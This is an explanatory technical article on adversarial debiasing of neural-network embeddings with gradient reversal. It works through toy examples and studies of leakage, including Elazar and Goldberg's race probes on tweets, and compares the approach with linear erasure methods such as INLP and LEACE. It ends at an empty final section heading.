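# Adversarial debiasing of embeddings with gradient reversal, with and without bias labels

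## How a reversed gradient removes information from an embedding

Adversarial debiasing trains a neural network so that its embedding, the network's internal description of an input, loses one chosen piece of information, such as the gender of a text's writer or the colour of an object in a photograph. Engineers use it when that information predicts the right answer in the training data but will not do so later, or when they do not want decisions to depend on it. The method adds a second predictor that learns to recover the unwanted information from the embedding, while the rest of the network learns to make that recovery fail. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal, which trains both parts in one pass of ordinary training.

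In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) built a training set for telling dogs from cats in which every dog is bright and every cat is dark. They sorted a public collection of 25,000 pictures by hand and kept 10,047. A network can separate these animals equally well by shape or by brightness, and brightness is the simpler feature to extract. A network that relies on brightness fails on new photographs, where both animals come in all shades. Brightness is here a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold where the model will be used.

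Deleting a cue from the input is often impossible because other features carry it too. Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022), who predicted COVID-19 test results from routine hospital measurements in *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training*, point out that healthy men and women have different reference ranges for blood tests. A model can therefore infer a patient's sex without being given it. Adversarial debiasing leaves the input unchanged and instead alters the embedding that the network computes from it.

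Adversarial debiasing splits the network in two at some layer. The part below the split is the encoder, which turns the input into an embedding, a vector of numbers. The part above is the task head, which predicts the desired label (dog or cat) from the embedding. The method attaches a third part at the split, the adversary, which uses the same embedding to predict something else, called the bias target (here, bright or dark). After training, the engineer discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and the task head.

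### The objective and the reversal layer

Write θ for the parameters of the encoder, φ for those of the task head and ψ for those of the adversary. Let T be the task head's loss, the number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and A the adversary's loss. Ganin and Lempitsky look for a saddle point of

T(θ, φ) − λ·A(θ, ψ)

where θ and φ make the expression as small as possible and ψ makes it as large as possible. Since A enters with a minus sign, the ψ that makes the whole largest is the one that makes A smallest, so the adversary becomes as good a predictor as it can. The encoder's parameters appear in both terms. They move to lower T and to raise A, and the reversal strength λ sets how much of one the encoder gives up for the other. With a learning rate μ, the three updates are:

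θ ← θ − μ(∂T/∂θ − λ·∂A/∂θ)

φ ← φ − μ·∂T/∂φ

ψ ← ψ − μ·∂A/∂ψ

Standard software for training networks computes the gradient of a single loss and moves every parameter against it. The minus sign in the first line is the only obstacle to using that procedure here. Without that sign, training would make the cue easier for the adversary to read from the embedding. A gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the adversary supplies the sign. It passes values forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. No mathematical function has both properties (the identity has derivative 1, not −λ), but the layer can still be implemented because the software lets a programmer define the forward and backward computations separately.

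In one training step on a batch of pet photographs, the encoder turns each photograph into an embedding. The task head takes the embedding and outputs a probability for "dog". The adversary receives the same embedding through the reversal layer and outputs a probability for "bright". The program compares both outputs with the known answers and adds the task loss T to the adversary loss A. During backpropagation, the gradient of A passes through the adversary with its ordinary sign, so the adversary gets better at predicting brightness. The reversal layer then flips the sign of this gradient and scales it by λ. Below that layer, it is added to the gradient of T, and the combined gradient pushes the encoder towards embeddings from which species is easier to predict and brightness is harder.

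The objective subtracts the adversary's loss, but the program adds the two losses because the reversal layer already contains the minus sign. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the longer version of the same work, mistakenly includes a formula with both the reversal layer and a minus sign in front of the adversary's loss. Programmed literally, that formula swaps the roles, so the encoder lowers the adversary's loss and the adversary raises it. The update rules a page earlier are correct.

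The layout has hardly changed since. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, a 2026 study of hiring scores, uses a shared encoder with one head that predicts the score, another that predicts the candidate's gender, and a reversal layer in front of the gender head. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses the same layout in a hate-speech classifier, with an adversary that predicts which of eight groups a post is about. Several adversaries can also share one embedding. Rohanian and colleagues attach three, for age, gender and ethnicity.

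### Two cues and two weights

An example small enough for pencil and paper shows what the reversed gradient does. Let the label be +1 or −1, equally often. A core cue always equals the label. A bias cue, also ±1, agrees with the label 90% of the time. The encoder has only two weights, and the embedding is a single number:

h = w₁·core + w₂·bias

Both weights start at 0. The task head and the adversary each pass h through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 0.5. The task head's output is the probability that the label is +1, and the adversary's output is the probability that the bias cue is +1. To keep the arithmetic short, neither head has weights of its own. Both use cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Its derivative with respect to h is the predicted probability minus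 the correct value, which is 1 if the label or cue is +1 and 0 otherwise.

When both cues in an example are +1, both heads output 0.5 but the correct value is 1, so each loss has derivative −0.5. The reversal layer turns the adversary's −0.5 into +0.5λ. The encoder receives the sum, −0.5(1 − λ), and raises both weights in proportion to 1 − λ.

Now take an example in which the core cue is +1 and the bias cue −1. The task head's derivative is again −0.5, but the adversary's is +0.5, since its correct value is now 0, and after reversal it is −0.5λ. The two gradients point the same way. The core weight moves up by 0.5(1 + λ) and the bias weight moves down by as much. Examples with all signs flipped give the same steps. Averaged over the 90% of examples in which the cues agree and the 10% in which they do not, the first update is proportional to

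core weight: 0.9·0.5(1 − λ) + 0.1·0.5(1 + λ) = 0.5 − 0.4λ

bias weight: 0.9·0.5(1 − λ) − 0.1·0.5(1 + λ) = 0.4 − 0.5λ

| λ | Step of the core weight | Step of the bias weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −0.225 |

At λ = 0, which is ordinary training, both weights grow, and the bias weight grows almost as fast as the core weight even though the core cue alone would be enough. At λ = 0.8, the bias weight stays at 0 and the core weight's step falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The core weight's step shrinks because the core cue predicts the bias cue 90% of the time, so the adversary can use it too. At λ = 1, the bias weight turns negative. At λ = 1.25, the core weight stops moving, and above that the encoder starts to unlearn the label.

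The intermediate lines of the calculation show that, at λ = 1, the examples in which the cues agree cancel out completely, so the first update comes entirely from the 10% in which they conflict. In this step, gradient reversal amounts to reweighting the data in favour of these exceptions.

The balance at λ = 0.8 is exact only for the first step. Once the core weight is above 0, the same λ pushes the bias weight slightly below 0. Whether a negative weight is a fault depends on the data. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a similar toy case. The model's inputs are a protected variable r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u, which is on average 1 higher when r is 1. Ordinary training gives both a weight of about 0.7. Adversarial training gives u a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6. These weights are right because the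 negative one cancels r's contribution to u, so u − r has the same distribution whatever r is. In the example with two cues, no such cancellation is possible.

### What the encoder minimises

Entropy, written H(b), measures in bits how uncertain the bias target b is before one has seen anything. For a cue that is +1 or −1 equally often it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(b|z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the embedding z. The difference is the mutual information between the two, the amount that the embedding tells about the bias target:

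I(z; b) = H(b) − H(b|z)

Kim and colleagues start from this quantity and want the encoder to minimise it. The difficulty is that nobody can compute H(b|z) directly, because that requires the true probability p(b|z) of each value of the bias target given the embedding. The adversary stands in for it. Call the adversary's output q(b|z). Its average cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

A = H(b|z) + E[KL(p(b|z) ‖ q(b|z))]

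KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two are equal. The best possible adversary therefore outputs p(b|z), and its loss is H(b|z). *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proves this for models of unlimited capacity. An encoder that raises the loss of an optimal adversary therefore raises H(b|z). H(b) depends only on the data, so raising H(b|z) lowers I(z; b) by the same amount.

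If the task head is also optimal, its loss is H(y|z), the remaining uncertainty about the label y, and the encoder minimises H(y|z) − λ·H(b|z). Xie and colleagues distinguish two cases. When the label and bias target are independent, as a face's identity and the lighting of the photograph are, both terms can reach their best value together, and λ doesn't affect the ideal solution. If they are correlated, the terms compete and the solution depends on λ. The two cues above are correlated, so an embedding with a bias weight of exactly 0 still holds 0.53 bits about the bias cue, because the core cue predicts it. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2020, shows in general that an embedding that keeps everything about the label must keep that much.

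All this assumes an optimal adversary. A real one has limited architecture and training, so the KL term is above 0. The reversed gradient pushes the encoder to raise A, whether the encoder does so by removing information about the bias target or by rearranging it into a form that this particular adversary decodes poorly.

In the two-cue example, setting the bias weight to −0.8 times the core weight makes the correlation between h and the bias cue exactly 0. An adversary that multiplies h by a weight, adds a constant and applies a sigmoid can then do no better than output 0.5 every time. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as for blind guessing, so its estimate of the mutual information between h and the bias cue is 0 bits. But with w₁ = 1, h is 0.2 when both cues are +1, −0.2 when both are −1, 1.8 when only the core cue is +1, and −1.8 when only the bias cue is +1. Each value identifies the bias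 cue with certainty, so the true mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. An adversary with a hidden layer could learn this pattern. The subtraction worked for Zhang and colleagues because their noise was continuous and blurred the sum, but it fails here because each combination of the two-valued cues gives a different h.

Rearranging the formula gives H(b) − A = I(z; b) − E[KL], so the encoder pushes down only a lower bound on the mutual information. An upper bound would be a better target, because the mutual information cannot exceed it. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) calls this a fundamental problem of adversarial approaches and notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large when the class of adversaries is restricted, as it must be in practice. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in a method whose own adversary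 had ended training with 0% of the gain over guessing that unprotected data allow. A newly trained adversary achieved 64% of that gain.

*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests training the adversary for more steps, which should bring its gradient closer to that of the optimal adversary. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) objects that an optimal adversary at every step leaves the encoder with gradients too small to follow. This objection applies early in training, when the cue is easy to read and a strong adversary is confident and correct. The derivative of cross-entropy is the predicted probability minus the correct value, so it is then close to 0 and the encoder receives almost no signal. More steps help late in training, when the cue is hard to read, because a strong adversary is then uncertain and its gradient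 is informative. In practice, the adversary therefore has to be weaker than optimal at the beginning, although the theory requires an optimal one throughout.

One compromise is to freeze the encoder while the adversary adapts to it, and then alternate. Xie and colleagues say this gives more control over the balance, but they chose simultaneous training with a reversal layer because others had found it easier to optimise. Ganin and Lempitsky tried training the encoder on the adversary's loss with the labels swapped, which gives stronger gradients early in training, and saw no significant improvement. Kim and colleagues add a term that rewards the encoder when the adversary's output is close to even odds. This addresses a separate weakness of gradient reversal, which trains the encoder to increase the adversary's loss, because that loss is highest when the adversary is confident and wrong.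 An embedding that produces confident errors still contains the cue with its sign flipped, and the adversary becomes accurate again as soon as its weights change sign too.

### The origin in domain adaptation

Ganin and Lempitsky were working on domain adaptation, rather than the removal of a social bias or a spurious cue. In domain adaptation, a model learns from labelled data in one domain (the source) and has to work on unlabelled data in another (the target). For instance, the source might be synthetic images, which can be generated with their labels, and the target might be unlabelled photographs. The adversary is trained to predict an image's domain from its embedding. If it cannot, the task head receives similar embeddings from both domains, and what it has learnt on the source should carry over to the target.

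Ganin and colleagues base their argument on a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow, the error on the target domain is at most the error on the source domain, plus a measure of how well a classifier can tell the domains apart, plus a constant. If the best such classifier has error rate ε, the measure is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 2 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing. The task head lowers the first term, and gradient reversal lowers the second. Neither lowers the constant, which is small only if some single classifier does well on both domains.

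Ganin and Lempitsky's first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, as the source domain. The target was MNIST-M, which they made by blending the same digits into random patches of colour photographs, where people can still read them easily. A network trained only on MNIST classified 57.5% of the MNIST-M digits correctly. With the adversary and the reversal layer, and with unlabelled MNIST-M images in half of every batch, accuracy rose to 81.5%. A network trained on MNIST-M with its labels reached 98.9%, so gradient reversal closed 58% of the gap without using target labels. The longer paper by Ganin and colleagues reports different accuracies for the same experiment (52.3% without adaptation, 76.7% with it and 96.0% for training on the target), but the share of the gap closed is similar, at 56%.

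The reversal strength was not constant. With p for the share of training completed, from 0 to 1, Ganin and Lempitsky used

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

The weight on the reversed gradient starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. It starts low because the adversary is untrained at first, and reversing its gradient would push the encoder in random directions. The schedule reduces only the gradient that reaches the encoder. The adversary learns at the full rate from the first step, so that it keeps pace with the task head. The schedule was not tuned.

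They also suggest judging λ, when the target domain has no labels, by whether the task error is low on held-out source data and the adversary's error is high. The first criterion is sound, but the second is unreliable unless the adversary is optimal, because a high error can mean either that the information is gone or that the adversary is poor.

Gradient reversal did not improve on the baseline accuracy of about 25% when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. In the other direction, it raised accuracy from 59.2% to 71.1%. Ganin and Lempitsky observe that a network trained on MNIST keeps the two domains far apart in its embedding, while one trained on the more varied SVHN already mixes them. Gradient reversal seems to need an encoder whose features already suit both domains at least roughly.

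### The projection term

Zhang and colleagues carried the idea over to fairness, with two changes. Their adversary reads the model's output instead of its embedding. To make predictions independent of a protected variable such as sex, it receives the prediction alone; to make them independent among people who have the same true label, a condition known as equality of odds, it receives the true label too. The other change concerns the gradient. Write g for the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights and a for the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. Plain reversal moves the weights against g − λa. Zhang and colleagues move them against

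g − proj(g onto a) − α·a

where α plays the part of λ. The middle term is the projection, the component of g that lies along a.

They added it because plain reversal can still help the adversary. When the task gradient has a large component along a, a step that improves the task also improves the adversary's predictions, unless λ is large enough to outweigh this. In the first step of the two-cue example, g = (−0.5, −0.4) and a = (−0.4, −0.5), which point in nearly the same direction. To first order, the adversary's loss changes in proportion to −0.4 + 0.41λ, which is −0.07 at λ = 0.8. The bias weight stays at 0, but the adversary still improves because the growing core weight gives it information about the bias cue. Its loss rises only when λ is above 0.98.

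With the projection, a sufficiently small step never lowers the adversary's loss. The remaining part of g is perpendicular to a, so it leaves that loss unchanged to first order, and the term with α then raises it. The projection is a multiple of a, ((g·a) / (a·a))·a, so the whole update is still gradient reversal, with a strength of α + (g·a) / (a·a) that is recomputed at every step. For the two cues, (g·a) / (a·a) is 0.98.

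The projection only prevents the encoder from helping the adversary in use, and does not remove information that this adversary cannot detect. With α = 0, the projected step for the two cues is proportional to (0.110, −0.088), so the bias weight is −0.8 times the core weight. A simple adversary can extract no bias information from the resulting embedding, but a better one can extract all of it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected variable. Adding the adversary raised the share of high-earning men that the model missed from 37% to 43%, while the share of high-earning women it missed stayed at 45%. This narrowed the gap between the sexes, but overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The experiment compares training with and without the adversary, so it does not measure the projection's separate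 effect. Even with the projection, the algorithm got stuck in local minima until Zhang and colleagues let α grow with the square root of the number of steps and shrank the learning rate to match. They call the method "often touchy". Talukdar and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for their objective but use the reversal layer without the projection.

Each of these experiments had labels for the adversary to predict. In domain adaptation, the labels require no annotation because we already know which collection each image came from. The census data includes a column for sex. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that someone knows the bias exists and that labels or statistics describing it are available. Neither assumption holds for many spurious cues. Nobody annotates a training set for phrases that happen to go with one answer, and nobody can label a cue they haven't noticed. The reversal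 layer works with any target, but it removes whatever the adversary learns to predict, even if that information is useful. Without bias labels, the problem is therefore choosing what the adversary should predict.

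## Race labels in tweets: what remains after the adversary fails

A bias target is easiest to choose when every training example is labelled for it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested gradient reversal in this case. They trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones while an adversary was trained to predict the writer's race from the embedding. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new predictor trained afterwards on the same embeddings still recovered race with better-than-chance accuracy.

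### The tweets and their labels

The tweets come from a corpus of 59.2 million that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. Blodgett's team inferred each writer's race from their location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets for which the inferred probability was above 80%, and used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white writers. They call the data an extreme case because the race label depends partly on the text. A network trained only to predict race from these tweets is right 83.9% of the time.

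The sentiment labels come from emojis. Elazar and Goldberg listed happy and sad ones, discarded tweets that contained both kinds, and deleted the emojis from the rest. For a second task, detecting whether a tweet had mentioned another user, they deleted the mentions. They used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, with each combination of task label and race equally frequent. Guessing race is therefore right half the time, even if the sentiment label is known.

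The encoder is an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and updates a vector of 300 numbers at each step. The final vector is the embedding. The task head and the adversary each have one hidden layer of 300 units, and a gradient reversal layer with λ = 1 comes before the adversary.

Without an adversary, the network classified sentiment with 67.4% accuracy. A probe predicted race from its embeddings with 64.5% accuracy, although the network had not been trained to encode race. When the network was trained on the mention task instead, the probe predicted race with 71.5% accuracy.

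### An adversary at chance and a probe above it

With gradient reversal, the adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% and fluctuated there for the rest of training. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its embeddings, using the adversary's architecture and the same tweets. The probe reached 56.0%. On 10,000 tweets, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of half a percentage point, so chance does not explain the 6 points above 50%.

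Gradient reversal reduced the probe's advantage over guessing from 14.5 points to 6.0, while sentiment accuracy fell by 2.7 points. On the mention task, the probe still reached 63.1% accuracy, retaining 61% of its earlier advantage over guessing.

Insufficient adversary capacity cannot explain the gap, because the probe had the same architecture. Elazar and Goldberg call the gap surprising and do not settle its cause. One likely cause, given the update rules, is that the probe learns from fixed embeddings, whereas the adversary learns from embeddings that change at every step in the direction that increases its loss.

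Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the first one encodes race. The adversary learns to predict race from the first number. If the encoder then encodes race in the second number instead and fills the first with noise, the adversary's accuracy drops to 50%, although the embedding contains as much information about race as before. The adversary now has to learn to use the second number, and by the time it does, the encoder may have moved the information again.

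The encoder also gets no gradient to remove the remaining race information once the adversary stops using it. For an adversary without a hidden layer, the gradient at the embedding is (q − b)·v, where q is the predicted probability, b the correct value (0 or 1) and v the adversary's weights. If the adversary puts no weight on the embedding dimension that encodes race, that dimension receives no gradient.

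Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder left some race information even in its encodings of the training tweets, so the problem was not only a failure to generalise. A probe trained on 90% of those tweets predicted race in the other 10% with 62.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

To find which part of the encoder leaked race, Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of a network trained without an adversary with the LSTM of a well-protected one, and vice versa. The probe reached 59.3% accuracy when only the word vectors were unprotected and 67.8% when only the LSTM was. Most of the leakage arose in the LSTM, but the word vectors contributed. Tweets contained rarer words when at least nine out of ten probes predicted their race label correctly than when the probes split evenly. The researchers suspect that rare words receive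 too few updates in training for the reversed gradient to remove race information from their vectors.

A new probe can also mislead if it learns patterns peculiar to one dataset. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments on age and gender in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. The original study had used tweets by 436 people for these experiments. On tweets by people who were not in the training data, probes of the debiased embeddings reached only 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender. On other collections of tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts, most results were within three points of 50%; the exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%. Probes of the network without an adversary transferred just as poorly to the other collections, so the retest shows that there was little lasting information about age or gender to remove, not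 that gradient reversal had worked.

Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. The race result is probably more robust, because the labels follow dialect and the probe did well on new tweets. However, those tweets came from the same corpus and were labeled the same way. A convincing test would train a new probe on fixed embeddings and evaluate it on people or sources that neither the adversary nor the probe has seen.

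### Larger, stronger and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer to as many as 8,000 units, varied λ between 0.5 and 5, and attached up to ten adversaries with different random starting weights to the same embedding. The table gives the accuracy of a new probe in each case. In the skewed data, 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class come from one group and 80% of those in the other class come from the other group. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets, because on skewed tweets it could have predicted race from sentiment alone.

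| Training | Race | Race, skewed data | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5% | 73.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 60.6% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2% | 63.8% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other λ | 56.8% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Larger adversaries and other values of λ did not help for race, and they made the results worse on the skewed data, though both helped for age and gender. The two rows marked "best" also look better than they should, because each is the lowest of five results on the same development tweets.

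Five adversaries were the only remedy that lowered leakage in every column. On the skewed data they also lowered sentiment accuracy, from 76.8% with one adversary to 71.5%. Training also became fragile. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50% accuracy. With five adversaries it stayed at chance for five passes through the data before it began to learn, and with ten it never learned. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, and adding hidden layers or dropout (randomly switching off units) did not help further.

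### Adversaries that have to differ

Several adversaries should help because each could find a different trace of race. Different starting weights do not ensure this, since all the adversaries receive the same embeddings and labels. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, found that the adversaries tend to learn similar features, so the ensemble behaves like a single adversary. The paper adds a term that penalises this overlap.

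Let Hᵢ be the table of hidden activations of adversary i, with one row per tweet in the batch and one column per hidden unit. The term is

λ_diff · Σ ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖²

with the sum over all pairs of different adversaries. Each entry of HᵢᵀHⱼ takes one unit from each adversary, multiplies their activations on every tweet and adds up the products. The double bars stand for the root of the sum of squared entries, so the term is 0 only if every such total is 0.

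With one unit per adversary and four tweets, the activations might be (1, 1, −1, −1) in both adversaries. The products of the paired activations then sum to 4, and the penalty is the square of that sum, 16. If the second adversary's activations are (1, −1, 1, −1), the sum and the penalty are both 0. The two units then split the tweets in unrelated ways, and the encoder has to remove both patterns to make both adversaries fail. Shrinking all the activations towards 0 would also lower the penalty, and Han and colleagues found that the adversaries do underfit when λ_diff is too large.

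They tested this on tweets from the same corpus, with 40% of the training data in each of two combinations of race and sentiment and 10% in each of the other two. The test data were balanced. Their encoder was DeepMoji, a network pre-trained on more than a billion tweets to predict emojis. They kept it fixed and trained two further layers on top. They report the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between groups in the share of a class's true members that the model classifies correctly. They also report the accuracy of a linear probe for race, applied to both the last hidden layer and the model's output.

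| Training | Sentiment accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Race from hidden layer | Race from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The orthogonality term cut the gap by about a third compared with the plain ensemble, and the results varied less between the ten runs. Adversarial training made the model's decisions much fairer, but a linear probe could still predict race from the hidden layer almost as well as before (third column). The training had reduced the task head's use of race without removing race from the embedding. Han and colleagues attribute the remaining race information partly to the fixed encoder.

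### Probes that use the task's features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that using any trained predictor to guide removal is a problem, because a probe for the bias target also uses task features. Removing whatever the probe uses can therefore harm task performance and leave part of the bias in place.

Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes ideal conditions for the probe. The encoder is fixed, and its embedding consists of two separate blocks, one with features caused by the bias and one with features for the task. The bias features alone separate the two values of the bias target perfectly with a linear boundary. The probe is a linear classifier that maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. (On separable data, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy approaches the same solution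 if training lasts long enough.) The proof also assumes a spurious correlation in which the task features predict the bias target too, for the examples nearest to the boundary of the ideal probe. Kumar and colleagues prove that the trained probe then always gives the task features some weight, which widens its margin but doesn't improve its accuracy.

Suppose the task is to predict a person's profession and the bias target is gender, both coded as +1 or −1, and the two agree for 90% of people. The embedding has a profession feature, which equals the profession, and a gender feature, which has the sign of the gender. The gender feature has size 1 for people whose gender and profession agree and size 3 for everyone else.

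| Gender | Profession | Share | Embedding | After one step of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1.8, −1.8) |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1.8, 1.8) |

A probe that uses only the gender feature is always right and has a margin of 1. A probe that adds the gender and profession features is also always right, with a margin of 1.41. The second is the maximum-margin probe, so it relies on profession as much as on gender.

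Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes information by following such probes. It trains a linear probe with weights w on fixed embeddings and subtracts from each embedding z the component that lies along w:

z ← z − ((w·z) / (w·w))·w

It then trains another probe on the result and repeats. In the example, the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie entirely along w, so both become (0, 0), which erases profession for 90% of people. The embeddings of the other 10% still encode profession and gender. A second step turns every embedding into zeros. Deleting the first number would have removed gender and left profession intact.

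For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues add a trainable linear layer on top of the fixed embedding and feed its output to the task head and the adversary. They assume the reverse of the earlier correlation, that the bias features help to predict the task label near the task head's boundary. Mixing a little of the bias features into the layer's output then widens the task head's margin. If the mixture is too small to change the sign of that output for any example, an adversary that thresholds the output at 0 makes the same predictions as before, so its accuracy does not reveal the change. Under further assumptions about the hardest examples, the embedding with bias features mixed in has a lower combined loss than the clean one, so training favors it.

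The assumption of a fixed encoder with neatly separated features is strong, and Kumar and colleagues dropped it in their experiments. They used four datasets, each with a task and a bias:

- MultiNLI, where the task is to detect whether one sentence contradicts another and the bias is the presence of negation words
- tweets with the mention task and the writer's gender
- tweets with sentiment and race, from the corpus that Elazar and Goldberg used
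- synthetic sentences, where the task is to detect a number word and the bias is sentence length

They varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the bias agree, from 0.5 upwards. To measure how much a classifier relies on the bias, they compared it with a clean classifier, trained on data in which the bias never varies. They compared the two classifiers' accuracy on the examples where the task label and the bias disagree. If the clean classifier gets 80% of these examples right and the other gets 60%, the spuriousness score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

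They first applied INLP to classifiers that were already clean, which a sound method should have left alone. On the synthetic data, task accuracy eventually fell to 50% for every κ, sooner when κ was high. On MultiNLI it fell to chance for every κ above 0.5, and on both sets of tweets it ended below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. At κ = 0.8 on the synthetic data, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh step. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

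Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI, though not to zero. On the other three datasets it made no significant improvement, and on the synthetic one it introduced a reliance on length that ordinary training did not produce. When Kumar and colleagues continued training a clean MultiNLI classifier with an adversary, its spuriousness score started to rise after six rounds.

They also point out that leakage does not necessarily mean debiasing failed. When the task label and the bias agree in 80% of examples, perfect task features predict the bias with 80% accuracy, so a probe with that accuracy does not prove that any bias features remain. This objection applies less to Elazar and Goldberg, who trained and tested their probes on balanced data, so their 56% cannot come from the sentiment label itself.

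One disagreement about the sentiment tweets remains unresolved. Han and colleagues found that the true-positive-rate gap fell by more than half with a single adversary, whereas Kumar and colleagues found no significant drop in reliance on race. The studies used different encoders and measures, and neither varied these one at a time.

### Linear erasure

INLP is one of several methods that leave the encoder unchanged and apply a linear map to its finished embeddings. These methods don't try to defeat every predictor, but they offer a clearer guarantee against linear ones. Given enough steps, INLP aims to remove all the information a linear classifier could use. On the tweets of Han and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of a linear race probe to 66.6%, compared with 84% to 85% after adversarial training. But it narrowed the true-positive-rate gap only from 31.8 to 25.1, and sentiment accuracy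 fell by three points.

R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), from 2022, returns to an adversarial game but restricts both sides. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it, a linear predictor is trained to recover the bias target while a linear transformation of limited rank is trained to prevent this. At the optimum, the linear predictor performs as badly as removing that many dimensions can make it, but this does not show how well a predictor with a hidden layer would perform.

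LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from 2023, needs no game and no repeated steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write its formula as

r(z) = z − Σ^½ P Σ^(+½) (z − μ)

where μ is the mean embedding and Σ the covariance matrix. The factor Σ^(+½), an inverse square root of Σ, rescales the embedding so that its directions are uncorrelated and equally spread. P picks out the one direction in which the two groups' means then differ, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. The result has the same mean in both groups, and among all linear maps with this property (with or without an added constant) it changes the embeddings least in squared distance.

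Equal means are necessary and sufficient to ensure that, for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor here multiplies the embedding by weights and adds a constant. This result is guaranteed only on the data used to fit the map.

In the table above, the mean embedding is (1.2, 0.8) for gender +1 and (−1.2, −0.8) for gender −1. Gender is exactly half the sum of the two features, so the formula reduces to subtracting the mean of each person's gender group from their embedding. *LEACE* (2023) also gives a formula for cases where the label of every example is known even when the model is in use. That formula subtracts the part of the embedding that a linear regression on the label predicts, which gives the same result here.

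The last column of the table retains more task information than INLP did, because the sign of the second number still gives everyone's profession. That number takes the same four values as the embedding with a bias weight of −0.8 in the earlier example with two cues, so again a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing about gender, while a probe with a hidden layer can identify it without error. Even a linear rule identifies gender correctly 90% of the time if its threshold is set by hand at 0, because it then predicts gender from profession. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

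Among people with profession +1, the number is 0.2 for one gender and 1.8 for the other, so a linear probe restricted to these people separates the genders perfectly. He and colleagues prove that this kind of leakage is unavoidable when the task label and the bias are correlated and a linear task head can still extract something about the task. Equalizing the overall group means then leaves them unequal within at least one task class.

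### Results from 2025 and 2026

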